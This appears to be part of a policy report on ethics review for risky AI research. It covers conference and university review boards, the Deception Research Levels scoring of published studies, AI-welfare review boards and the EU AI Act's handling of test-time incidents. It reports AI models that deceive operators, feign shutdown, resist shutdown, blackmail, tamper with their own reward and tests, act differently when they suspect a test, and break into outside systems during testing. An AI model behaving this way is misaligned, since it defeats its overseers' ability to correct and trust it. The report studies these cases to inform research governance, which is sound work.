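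*Independence.* Outsiders are harder for a company to pressure but easy to ignore or dismiss, as happened at Google and Axon. Insiders know more, but they may have to judge the work of colleagues or of the managers who decide their careers. Stanford partly addresses this by keeping the panel's first comments anonymous. Jordan proposes that each institution run its own board, register it with a government agency and send the riskiest projects to a federal committee. Jordan also warns that boards have been stacked and captured by powerful interests, and registration alone would not prevent either.

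Researchers will not describe an unpublished method to a board that might leak it, but outsiders cannot judge a board that works entirely in secret. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and it lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. Stanford could publish its number of refusals without embarrassing anyone. Jordan proposes a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials, and points out that drug companies have registered trials without giving away trade secrets. For dangerous AI work, a register could give the purpose of a study and the board's decision but leave out the method.

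Jordan wants AI boards to have the same powers as existing review committees, which can stop research. Boards without enough resources or authority, or without a proper appeals process, have frustrated researchers into deliberately breaking the rules. A board that can refuse research also needs a clearly defined scope, which Jordan's scheme does not give it. The scheme sends tests of "kill switch" mechanisms in mature AI systems to the federal committee for advice, but exempts people who buy a commercial AI system to study its characteristics. Palisade's shutdown tests on commercial models arguably fit both descriptions.

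Jordan's four risk levels mostly measure how far a system interferes with people's ability to think and decide for themselves. For example, an autocorrect program that weakens people's grammar is at level 2. This makes it hard to assign a level to a model that resists shutdown.

### Delay, inconsistency and paperwork

Critics of ethics boards expect them to be slow. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that an extra ethics stage could delay decisions and might be open to abuse. There is some evidence of abuse. In 2021, a few NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers only because the results were badly presented.

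The delays have been short. Stanford's one to two weeks hardly matter to applicants who wait from August to November for a grant decision. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) set aside two weeks in July for the main ethics reviews and a further period for emergencies. Two weeks would matter more to a company than to a professor, especially if every change to an experiment required a new review. The company could reduce these delays by keeping reviewers on call and approving standard test set-ups in advance.

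Inconsistency is a more serious problem. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more than random flagging would have produced, which is an overlap of less than one paper. Still, a paper's chance of being flagged depended heavily on who read it. When two specialist ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical issue.

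Growth has probably made this worse. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers. If reviewers still flagged 3.2% of main-track papers, as they did in 2023, they would flag about 690 a year.

Defenders can reply that scientific review is inconsistent as well. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that 203 papers in the same experiment won a recommendation to accept from only one of the two committees. Scientists tolerate this because they can submit a rejected paper to another conference. A researcher whose laboratory has a single board cannot do that, so a board that can refuse research needs an appeal process.

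Research review also needs narrower questions than "Is there an ethical issue?", which reviewers can easily disagree on. One such question is whether an agent can reach the internet, since two competent engineers should nearly always agree on the answer.

Paperwork can also replace judgement. *Atomist or holist* lists a lack of guidance, high opportunity costs and institutional pressure among the problems with the impact statements that conferences ask authors to write. At NeurIPS in 2022, reviewers flagged more than 112 main-track papers for ethics review without giving a reason, so the ethics reviewers had to work out what the problem was.

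In 26 of the 35 small projects, Stanford's panel identified a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. But it offered ways to reduce a risk in only six, and one medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped to decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Writing the statement had some value in itself. An engineer told the interviewers that the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because the panel was going to read the statement.

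### The danger of slowing defensive research

People will blame a board for approving an experiment that goes wrong, but probably nobody will know if it refuses one that would have produced a good defence. A cautious board therefore has a reason to refuse too much, and research on self-preservation looks alarming in an application. A nervous board might well have turned down Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which proved useful.

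None of the trials measured this drawback. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often, but reviewers may have flagged weaker papers. NIH's pause on tuberculosis projects is better evidence, though it comes from biology.

Stanford's record is the best evidence against the worry that reviewers who raise objections will inevitably block research. Its panel sent back 16 of 41 proposals in the first year and eventually supported every one. The founders wanted panel members to act as coaches, but they admit that professors tend to slip into judging.

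That reply has limited force because most of these cases were not dangerous experiments. None of these bodies has published a decision on a study that deliberately gave an AI system a dangerous tendency, such as resisting shutdown. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the risks in Stanford's first year into 14 themes. One covered people who misuse a technology and another covered malfunctions and user errors, but none covered a system that works as its makers intended and acts against its operators. The categories on the NeurIPS flag also omit this risk. Some papers on model organisms may have gone through the conference under another category, but the published counts would not show them. Axon's drone was a weapon, but a person would have flown it and decided when to fire.

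Nobody knows whether an ethics panel would refuse most studies of AI self-preservation, simulated conflict and autonomous ethical judgement, or approve them without understanding them. Finding out would be fairly cheap. For their 2022 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners wrote six imaginary research proposals to train ethics committees. Someone could write a similar set about model organisms and agents with live tools, give it to several panels separately, and compare their decisions.

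## Proposed review schemes, tried on real studies

An ethics panel would have few rules for judging a plan to train a model to resist shutdown. Several researchers have written rules it could use, and applying them to published studies can show how well they work.

### Extending biology's list to language models

One approach is to borrow biology's list of dangerous outcomes. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) looked for language-model counterparts to seven categories that a US biosecurity advisory board published in 2007. Those categories closely resemble the outcomes in the 2026 policy. One is work that disrupts immunity. Grinbaum and Adomaitis treat the tools people use to catch false content, such as fact-checking software, as their immunity, which language models disrupt by improving faster than the tools do. Another category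 is work that changes which species a germ can infect. Its counterpart is the falling cost of building a model, which widens the range of people who could misuse one.

Under their recommendations, researchers would run standard tests of how easily people could abuse a model, have independent testers attack it to find unintended harms, and publish the results with the model. They would also check the quality of the training data and hide a watermark in the model's output so that software could recognise it as machine-made.

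These are sensible precautions for releasing a model, but the list doesn't help a reviewer decide which experiments to examine. Most of its categories describe the effects of language models on society as a whole. Palisade's shutdown test did not make models cheaper or people more dependent on them, and neither would a far riskier test with live tools, so a reviewer could not use the list to distinguish between them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would classify all research on powerful generative AI as being of concern, which would not help a committee distinguish between forty applications for such research. They do not want to prohibit the research, and they value the label partly for its political symbolism.

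Grinbaum and Adomaitis's history of the biology debate gives good reason to distrust stated purposes. In 2005, scientists who had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus gave historical curiosity as a motive, then added in a late revision of their paper that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Williams-Jones (2026) argues more broadly in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that focusing on intentions misses the risks that arise as research circulates and other people put it to new uses. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would therefore share responsibility among everyone involved, from the people who choose the training data to the final user. That is fair when assigning blame for harm, but before an experiment one particular person has to answer the reviewer's questions.

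Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants safeguards to begin early in the research because AI is hard to govern later. A researcher would assess the possible misuse of a project while still planning it, work through a checklist, register the plan and consult an ethics committee. Registration would be particularly useful for shutdown tests, because their results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. If researchers had to file their prompts in advance, readers would know whether they had tried many versions and reported only the most alarming one.

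The difficulty with Brenneis's proposal is that it would need committees with a wider remit as well as earlier applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that many ethics guidelines exempt research without human subjects and research on public or repurposed datasets. Betley and colleagues studied a model and adapted their insecure code from an earlier project, so a committee could have declined to review their plan on either ground.

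### The Deception Research Levels

The most detailed scheme is the Deception Research Levels (DRL), which Starace and colleagues modelled on the biosafety levels. It applies only to systems that deceive, and they take their definition of deception from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. An agent *S* deceives another agent *T* about a statement *φ* if all of the following hold:

1. *S* intentionally causes a decision or action by *T*.
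2. *T* believes *φ*, and *φ* is false.
3. *S* does not believe that *φ* is true.

"Belief" here means a pattern of behaviour, so researchers can test for it without settling whether machines have minds. An agent believes *φ* if it acts as though *φ* is true and would act differently if it observed that *φ* was false. Suppose a poker program bets heavily on a weak hand and its opponent folds. If *φ* is "the program has a strong hand", the fold shows that the opponent accepted *φ*. To find out whether the program also accepted *φ*, researchers can deal it a strong hand in the same position and see whether its strategy changes.

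Intention is defined similarly. The program intended the fold if another bet would have worked just as well if the fold were guaranteed. A true statement can be deceptive under this definition if it leads someone to a false conclusion. Software bugs and falsehoods that language models produce by mistake are not deceptive.

If a system meets the definition, the reviewer scores the research from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. The first is how many of five ethical principles someone could violate by misusing it. The principles are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's freedom to decide, being fair, and being understandable and accountable.

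| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles compromised | None, or minimally | One or two, partly | Several | All five |
| Severity | Inconvenience at most | Recoverable harm | Significant, possibly lasting harm | Critical, irreversible or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | Immediate correction | Correction with effort | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
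| Scale | An individual | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society or several platforms |
| Vulnerability | General population, no targeting | General population, bounded setting | May affect vulnerable people | Targets vulnerable people |

Severity refers to the worst case, however unlikely. The highest of the five scores sets the level, because an average could hide one serious risk. Each level adds its own safeguards to those of the levels below.

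| Level | Safeguards added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ethics committee approval; a record of how the system deceives and why; disclosure to users and in publications |
| 2 | A separate code store with a log of who uses it; sensitive methods left out of public code; a discussion of misuse in every paper |
| 3 | Methods to detect and counter the deception, developed and published alongside it; registration; a named person in charge; monitoring that can stop the experiment; outside review before publication |
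| 4 | Vetted staff only; notice to a government body; an independent security audit; redacted, staged or no publication; a watch for misuse afterwards |

The most distinctive rule, at level 3, requires researchers to build a defence alongside the harmful ability. The most surprising may be at level 1, where even a student whose program bluffs at cards needs approval from an ethics committee. The committee might well reply that the study has no human subjects.

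The scheme is voluntary. Starace and colleagues suggest that ethics committees use it when they review deception research, that authors state their study's level when they submit a paper, and that funders require more of studies at level 3 or above.

### The eight scores

Starace and colleagues applied the scheme to eight published systems. Two deceive opponents in simple games. One hides which side it is on, and the other, Solly, bluffs at Liar's Poker. A third lies in free conversation while playing Werewolf, a party game with secret roles. The researchers also scored Meta's Cicero, the insecure-code models of Betley and colleagues, and the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues.

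The last two systems got the highest level. Dogra and colleagues built a program that acts as a lobbyist, drafting amendments to real US bills. Each amendment secretly benefits a particular company, and the program rewords it until another model has trouble identifying the company. Denison and colleagues trained models on increasingly serious ways of gaming their instructions, starting with flattery. Some models then rewrote their own reward, the score that steers training, and altered the tests that would have revealed the change.

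| System | Principles | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Average (not used) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role player | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Solly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Werewolf player | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Cicero | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Insecure-code models | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Sleeper agents | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |
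| Artificial lobbyist | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Reward-tampering models | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4 |

The highest-score rule raises the rating of the study on insecure-code models. Severity gets a 2 because programmers know how to patch the security holes. A company cannot take back leaked data but can follow standard procedures for a breach, which gives another 2. Scale gets only a 1 because each user would have to run the bad code. Vulnerability gets a 2 because the likely victims are novice programmers. With the 3 for principles, the average is (3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 2.0, the same as for Cicero, but the highest-score rule puts the study at level 3.

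Starace and colleagues say it would be indefensible to give these models the same safeguards as a Werewolf player, since the models exist only to cause harm that the user does not notice. The conclusion is reasonable, but the score that decided the study's level is only a count of compromised principles. A reviewer who judged two principles to be partly compromised instead of three would have put the study at level 2.

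That one point would have mattered in practice, because at level 3 Betley and colleagues would have had to develop a defence before publishing. Other groups developed the defences now known after reading their work. Hubinger and colleagues would have found the requirement even harder to meet, because their main finding was that the standard defences failed.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that level 3 requires methods the field does not yet have, and they treat this as a sign of where research is most needed. But if level 3 had been a condition of publication, developers might not have learned that their safety training did not work. A better rule would require researchers to attempt a defence and publish the attempt even if it fails.

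### A model trained to resist shutdown

None of the eight studies was about shutdown. Suppose a team wants to test detection methods and trains an agent to keep working after its operator tells it to stop.

In one version, the agent replies that it will not stop until it has finished the task. The operator believes nothing false, so the agent does not meet the second condition of the definition. It therefore does not count as deceptive, and the scheme assigns it no level or safeguards.

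In another version, the agent reports that it has shut down but keeps running in the background. Now *φ* is "the agent is off". This version is deceptive because the operator believes *φ* and goes home, while the agent acts on the fact that it is still running. For a small agent in a sealed test, a reviewer might give 3 for principles, 2 for severity, 3 for reversibility (since hidden habits can survive safety training), and 1 each for scale and vulnerability. The average is again 2.0 and the level again 3. If the team also trained the agent to fool its detectors, the study would move to level 4, which covers any mechanism designed to evade detection.

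An agent that lies is harder to catch but not always more dangerous. An agent that openly refuses to stop and locks staff out of a factory's controls could do far more damage than one that lies in a sealed test. The scheme would also not cover the help-desk assistant that de la Fuente and Conmy trained, because it argued for its own survival without deceiving anyone.

The definition also covers only some research on simulated conflict and autonomous ethical judgement. Payne's crisis games meet it when a model announces one move to mislead its opponent and makes another, but a war game in which the models openly escalate does not. A program like Delphi that gives bad moral verdicts does not meet the definition unless it is misleading someone.

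Starace and colleagues meant the scheme to cover only deception, so these gaps are a reason not to use it unchanged for other research. Someone could keep the scores and safeguards but replace the opening test with another, such as whether the system resists a clear order from an authorised operator. The duty at level 3 would suit such research well, because it would require a team that built an agent to resist shutdown to also build a reliable way of stopping it.

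### How far to trust the scores

Starace and colleagues did all the scoring themselves and say that other reviewers might score differently. Some of their scores are hard to reconcile. They gave the sleeper agents, which no standard safety method had fixed, a 3 for reversibility. They gave the reward-tampering models a 4, although Denison and colleagues had written only that the habit "might not be easy to remove". Starace and colleagues reason that a model that edits its own tests damages the means of correcting it. Still, this was the reward-tampering study's only 4, and a 3 would have put the study at level 3. The sleeper agents arguably belong at level 4, because their makers designed them to hide their bad behaviour.

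They were more lenient with their own research. They had built a game character that works out what a player wants and steers the player towards something else. True but misleading statements made up 95.8% of its successful deception. They described the approach as "a template with no demonstrated defense" but gave it a 2 for reversibility, partly because players can recover from a lost game. They had given the artificial lobbyist a 4, partly because of the lack of a stable defence.

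A low score can be justified, since the players were AI agents and the character changed their behaviour by only 7.3 percentage points overall. But a 3 would have required Starace and colleagues to develop the missing defence. Researchers should not grade their own projects when a single point can add that much work.

The highest-score rule also magnifies honest mistakes. Suppose a study deserves a 2 on all five dimensions, and a reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making none is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the study has about a 41% chance of being placed at level 3. If the scores were averaged, one mistake would raise the result only from 2.0 to 2.2. Scores that are too low rarely matter under the highest-score rule, because all five would have to be too low to change the result. If a 3 counted only when a second reviewer independently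 gave it too, the chance of wrongly reaching level 3 would fall to about 5%.

It is also unclear how much the five dimensions affect the reviewers' judgements. Counting the game character, five of the nine systems got the same score on every dimension, which suggests that the reviewers formed an overall impression and then filled in the numbers. In borderline cases, two of the reviewers turned out to have used the same unwritten test, roughly whether the deception would work outside the laboratory, and they now recommend it for such cases. This test may be more useful than some of the dimensions, and it is much quicker to apply.

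Starace and colleagues admit that the scheme would not have flagged Cicero in advance, because Meta neither wanted nor expected it to deceive anyone. They may be underrating the scheme, because Cicero's design included a filter that discarded messages revealing hostile plans, and a reviewer could have guessed from this that Cicero would mislead people. But the reviewer would have had to read the design closely, and a team that believes it is building an honest negotiator has no reason to fill in a form about deception.

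Both level 4 studies, at the top of the scale, are already public, which poses a difficulty for the scheme. It would have required Denison and colleagues to notify a government body, pass an outside audit and withhold critical details. But they warn developers that rewarding small kinds of cheating can lead to worse ones, and developers need the details to check their own training. The case for withholding parts of the artificial lobbyist is stronger. Dogra and colleagues ran it on 4,500 real bills, and anyone who wanted to hide a favour in legislation could use the method as it stands.

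### A review board for the AI systems themselves

The schemes described so far protect people. Some AI safety researchers have also discussed a board that would review experiments to protect the AI systems in them, much as an IRB protects human subjects. It could be voluntary, and a company could run it internally.

One reason for having such a board is that an experiment could wrong the AI systems it studies. The other is to protect AI systems' future trust in people. People may one day want to bargain with a system whose goals differ from theirs, for instance by offering it something in return for admitting what it wants. The offer will fail if the system has good reason to think that such offers are always tests.

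An IRB normally requires informed consent, which people can withdraw at any time. Giving AI systems an unlimited right to refuse would be unwise, because a model with something to hide would refuse exactly the experiments that might expose it. It could also claim that an experiment felt unbearable, which nobody could check. The proposal therefore includes several limited versions of consent:

- **A refusal budget.** The model may decline a small share of experiments, such as 1%.
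- **A package deal.** The model accepts all experiments or none, and if it accepts none, the company will probably not put it into service.
- **A threshold.** Researchers describe the experiment to many copies of the model, and if more than a set share refuse, all of them may opt out.
- **Consent by sampling.** Researchers keep asking copies until enough have agreed, and use only those.

A refusal budget works if a few experiments cause most of the suffering and no small group of experiments provides most of the safety benefit. Neither is known to be true. If a company ran 1,000 experiments and only eight could expose a scheming model, a model with a budget of ten refusals could refuse all eight.

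Consent by sampling can distort the results. Suppose 20 of every 100 copies would resist shutdown. If a quarter of those agree to the test, along with three quarters of the other 80, the researchers test 5 copies that resist and 60 that comply. They would measure a resistance rate of about 8% when the true rate is 20%. One copy's agreement also probably means little if the researchers keep asking until they get it.

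Other parts of the proposal would be less burdensome. Software could monitor for signs that a model is distressed or wants to leave, and alert someone outside the research team who could pause the experiment. Researchers could also debrief the model afterwards by explaining that the scenario was not real. The debrief might do little good if the conversation ends a moment later, since the distress would have ended anyway.

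### Tests that depend on deceiving the model

Such a board would clash with safety research over honesty. If Anthropic had asked for informed consent before its blackmail experiment, it would have had to tell Claude that the executive did not exist. Models sometimes behave better when they suspect a test, so full disclosure would probably have made Claude look safer than it was. A rule against all deception would end most tests of this kind.

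IRBs face the same problem with people and sometimes waive consent, usually on condition that researchers explain the deception afterwards. A board for AI systems could do the same and publish its exceptions. It could also forbid only certain lies. The clearest candidate in the proposal is lying about deals. Researchers could tell a model about a fake shutdown, but if they offered it a reward for confessing, they would have to give it that reward. They could also keep records so that somebody could compensate a model later.

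Another idea is a signal that developers would use only when telling the truth. The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues used a similar device, a signature check. But if every genuine instruction carried such a signal and no test did, a model could recognise a test by the signal's absence. Developers would have to save it for rare occasions, such as an offer of a deal, so that its absence at other times would not reveal a test.

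With these limits, the board would leave most existing experiments alone. The strongest argument for it is that it would help build future trust, since a promise about deals is easy to make now and impossible to backdate. The argument for protecting current models from distress depends on whether they can feel any, which a review board cannot determine.

### Consciousness research and the proposed moratorium

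Some researchers study that question, and their work has its own dual-use problem. A discovery about what makes a system conscious could help people avoid building conscious systems, or help them build such systems and mistreat them. For this reason, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 for a global moratorium on AI consciousness research, according to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025).

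Butlin and Lappas oppose a moratorium on consciousness research. They argue that if researchers identified a feature that consciousness requires, companies could leave it out of their products. Better tests could also help a company detect a conscious system before releasing it by mistake. Their most important argument is that such a system might appear even if nobody studied consciousness. They give the example of Perceiver, an AI design whose makers unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", an arrangement for sharing information that one leading theory associates with consciousness. A moratorium, they argue, would stop researchers looking for warning signs while companies kept building AI systems.

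This argument is convincing for theory and testing. It is much weaker for projects that try to create a conscious system, because refusing those might prevent one from existing. Butlin and Lappas largely accept this. They would allow such projects only if the work contributed significantly to preventing mistreatment or understanding the risks, and included effective measures to minimise suffering. An organisation that found it had built a conscious system by accident should generally pause and not release it.

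Butlin and Lappas's other principles say that organisations should proceed gradually and consult outside experts as they go, share information except for details that would let irresponsible people copy a conscious system, and admit uncertainty in public statements. A chatbot that insists it could not possibly be conscious would break the last principle, because many experts think AI consciousness is possible. The principles are voluntary, though a funder could require them. Butlin and Lappas want every organisation doing advanced AI research to adopt them, whether or not it studies consciousness.

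They also suggest learning from animal research, where scientists try to replace animals, reduce the number they use and refine procedures to cause less harm. These rules would be easy to apply to shutdown tests. A team could try a simpler model first, run only as many tests as its statistics require, and end each scenario as soon as the model has made its choice. Biyani and colleagues already did something like the last step by recording only what the model did next.

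When they wrote, Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to think any existing system was conscious. They cite a survey of scientific theories that Butlin had worked on, which listed 14 possible indicators of consciousness and found no system with more than a few. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, had estimated at least a 25% chance that language models would have conscious successors within a decade, but he warned readers not to take the number too seriously.

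The theories disagree most sharply about machines that maintain themselves. The neuroscientist Mark Solms thinks a system that preserved itself and had to balance several needs would be conscious, and that people could build one. Anil Seth, who also connects consciousness with survival, thinks only living things can have it. The self-regulating robots that Man and Damasio proposed come close to what Solms describes. Under Butlin and Lappas's principles, wanting a more capable robot would not be a good enough reason to build such a robot. A language model that reads an invented shutdown notice is a much weaker candidate for protection, even if it produces more eloquent protests.

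### A committee that can say no

The boards in the previous section mostly gave advice. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that when ethics reviews have no power, everyone can record a danger without anyone stopping it. They propose an institutional veto, aimed mainly at military use. A committee could block the transfer or deployment of research, but researchers would stay free to investigate and publish.

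The proposal's sample committee for a university has eight members: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto requires five votes, and the committee has 30 days to decide. It publishes its reasons, researchers can appeal to a separate board, and the committee reconsiders each veto every year. It can act only on grounds set in advance. Under the sample rules for autonomous systems, it can veto research only if the research applies directly to weapons that lack meaningful human control and has a specific military connection, such as defence funding. The proposal also protects committee members from retaliation.

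If Axon's ethics board had held this power, its eight-to-four vote against armed drones would have decided the matter, and no one would have resigned. Restricting the power to fixed grounds is also a good answer to the fear that a committee would block whatever it disliked.

Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a small mathematical model. When *n* people or organisations share responsibility, and each coordinates with probability *α*, the fraction of responsibility that anyone can enforce is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six of them and *α* = 0.95, that is about 13%. The formula describes a real problem. OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests is a fair example, because the people who approved it lacked information their colleagues had. But the model is not evidence that a veto would solve the problem, because it defines the enforceable fraction as 100% when there is a veto.

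The historical evidence is somewhat better. Sahoo and colleagues point to IRBs, export controls and nuclear inspections, which they credit with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine when some had predicted 20 to 30. All of these have the force of law, whereas the proposed veto would rely mostly on university contracts, grant conditions and the rules of conferences and websites that host models. Those can bind the people who accept them, but a company that funds its own research and sells its own product can avoid nearly all of them.

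The exemption for publication creates a bigger gap. Payne released the code for the nuclear crisis games, so a defence ministry could download it without a committee's approval. Sahoo and colleagues are inconsistent about this exemption, since their sample grant condition requires a committee to review research on autonomous systems before publication as well. The veto could suppress defensive research if it covers publication, but otherwise it works only for research that stays private until someone licenses it.

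DARPA's ASIMOV programme would be a more realistic test, because it is clearly defence-funded and one of its contractors is the University of New South Wales. The university's committee would have to decide whether a benchmark for the ethics of autonomous weapons counts as a direct application to weapons without meaningful human control. The military could use the benchmark to reject a dangerous weapon or to justify buying one, so eight sensible members might well split four to four, one vote short of a veto.

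The veto would come too late for research on self-preservation. An agent that resists shutdown is most likely to cause an accident while researchers are testing it, and Sahoo and colleagues deliberately exempt that stage. The models that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 did so during tests, before anyone had asked to transfer or deploy the results.

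## Legal analysis: who could require review

A committee whose power comes from university contracts and conference rules cannot stop a company that pays for its own experiments. A law could, but neither the European Union nor the United States has one that requires outside approval before researchers train a model to resist shutdown or test whether it does. The EU deliberately exempts most research. In the United States, the Constitution protects much of what a reviewer might want to stop, and Congress has not passed any of the main bills on advanced AI.

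### What the EU's AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act works much like a product-safety law, so most of its duties begin when a company brings a product to market. Article 2 exempts models and systems built specifically for scientific research and put to use for that "sole purpose". It also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also exempt, whoever runs them.

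Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that model organisms probably qualify as scientific research. The Act does not define the term, so Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, a chemist who uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions is doing scientific research, while a company that uses a pilot plant to improve its production process is doing product research. By this analogy, the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained resemble the chemist's work, because the models stayed in a laboratory and the researchers trained them to demonstrate a failure.

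Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, and findings from pure research often end up in products. Anthropic, for example, later used its blackmail experiment to improve Claude. Claude was also a commercial model, so the exemption for models built solely for research could not apply to it. But even where the Act applies, its duties fall mainly on the company that sells the model. An outside group such as Palisade can run a shutdown test on that model without asking any European authority.

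Publicly releasing a model organism could end its exemption. Pistillo cites Hacker and colleagues, who say that a publicly released model arguably no longer has research as its only purpose. Release would be a sensible place for the legal boundary because it is the step that nobody can undo.

Most model organisms would be too small for this to matter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than roughly 10²³ computing operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch, that is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²², less than a quarter of the threshold. The strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations, more than 400 times as many as Tice and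 colleagues used.

Under Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, all researchers should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Review boards could use this as a basis for oversight if such standards existed for shutdown tests. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

### What the Act requires of the largest developers

Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning society-wide risk, must evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up with other independent experts.

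A company that signs the code agrees to assess risks throughout a model's life, from development through release, and to choose trigger points for lighter checks. A trigger could be a certain amount of training, a new stage of development or access to new tools. The company must carry out a full assessment at least before it places the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines apply these lifelong duties from the start of a model's first large training run, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

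The tool trigger is the closest the code comes to prior review of a risky experiment. AISI relied on an outdated judgement when it gave its agents internet access, and a trigger of this kind would have prompted a new judgement. But the company chooses its own triggers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must say whether outsiders influence its decision to go ahead, and it may answer that they do not. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives an unredacted copy of the company's general safety framework, which is much less informative than the plan for a particular test.

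The code also makes companies do more of this research, because they cannot assess whether a model might escape human control without testing for it. A law that required evaluations but also required a committee to review each one first would delay the testing it was meant to bring about.

These duties may not apply to models that a company never releases. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. On a literal reading, a company could keep its most dangerous model in the laboratory indefinitely without having any duties under these rules.

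Pistillo offers a way round this. The Act covers AI systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union", which could include a tool for its European staff. A general-purpose model built into such a system counts as placed on the market, even if no customer sees it. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing use in internal processes as an example. However, the Act's recitals make an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

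Pistillo thinks the question is open. It matters because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. If Pistillo is right, the Act could apply to an AI agent that runs a company's experiments while exempting the experiments themselves.

### The first test of the boundary

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, soon after the first hacking incidents became public. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to general-purpose model companies as a group, with extra questions for the makers of the most powerful models.

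In October, Euronews reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November, the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

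Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission may investigate, because the attacks happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the dispute, citing Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell also thought it a stretch to argue that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

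Scannell has the better argument about testing itself. The exemption names testing, and the European Commission tells the public in *Scope and objectives* that research and development before release are not subject to the Act. The exception for real-world testing does little to help the Commission because it seems meant for deliberate trials. It would better fit an experiment like AISI's, in which the testers chose to connect their agents to the internet, although AISI is a British government body.

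The Commission has a stronger argument about the companies' wider duties. People quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company must keep assessing the risks of a model already on the European market, and these plausibly include the risks of running it with reduced safeguards. This argument might work for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe at the time, but it is much weaker for the unreleased prototype.

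OpenAI seems to have taken some of these duties seriously. Euractiv reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agrees that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It has not found that either company broke the law, though it could eventually impose fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

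If the Commission wins, companies will have a strong financial reason to seal their test environments, but they still won't need anyone's permission to run a test. Under the official's theory, the Act applies only once an agent has escaped, so a company would be punished for a failed experiment without anyone having to review the plan beforehand.

### Free speech in the United States

A US law that made researchers get permission to publish would face a constitutional problem, because courts presume that prior restraints, in which a government forbids speech in advance, are unlawful. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this doctrine to proposals to classify AI research as secret and to license the release of AI models. Its analysis is also a good guide to what a compulsory review board could legally do.

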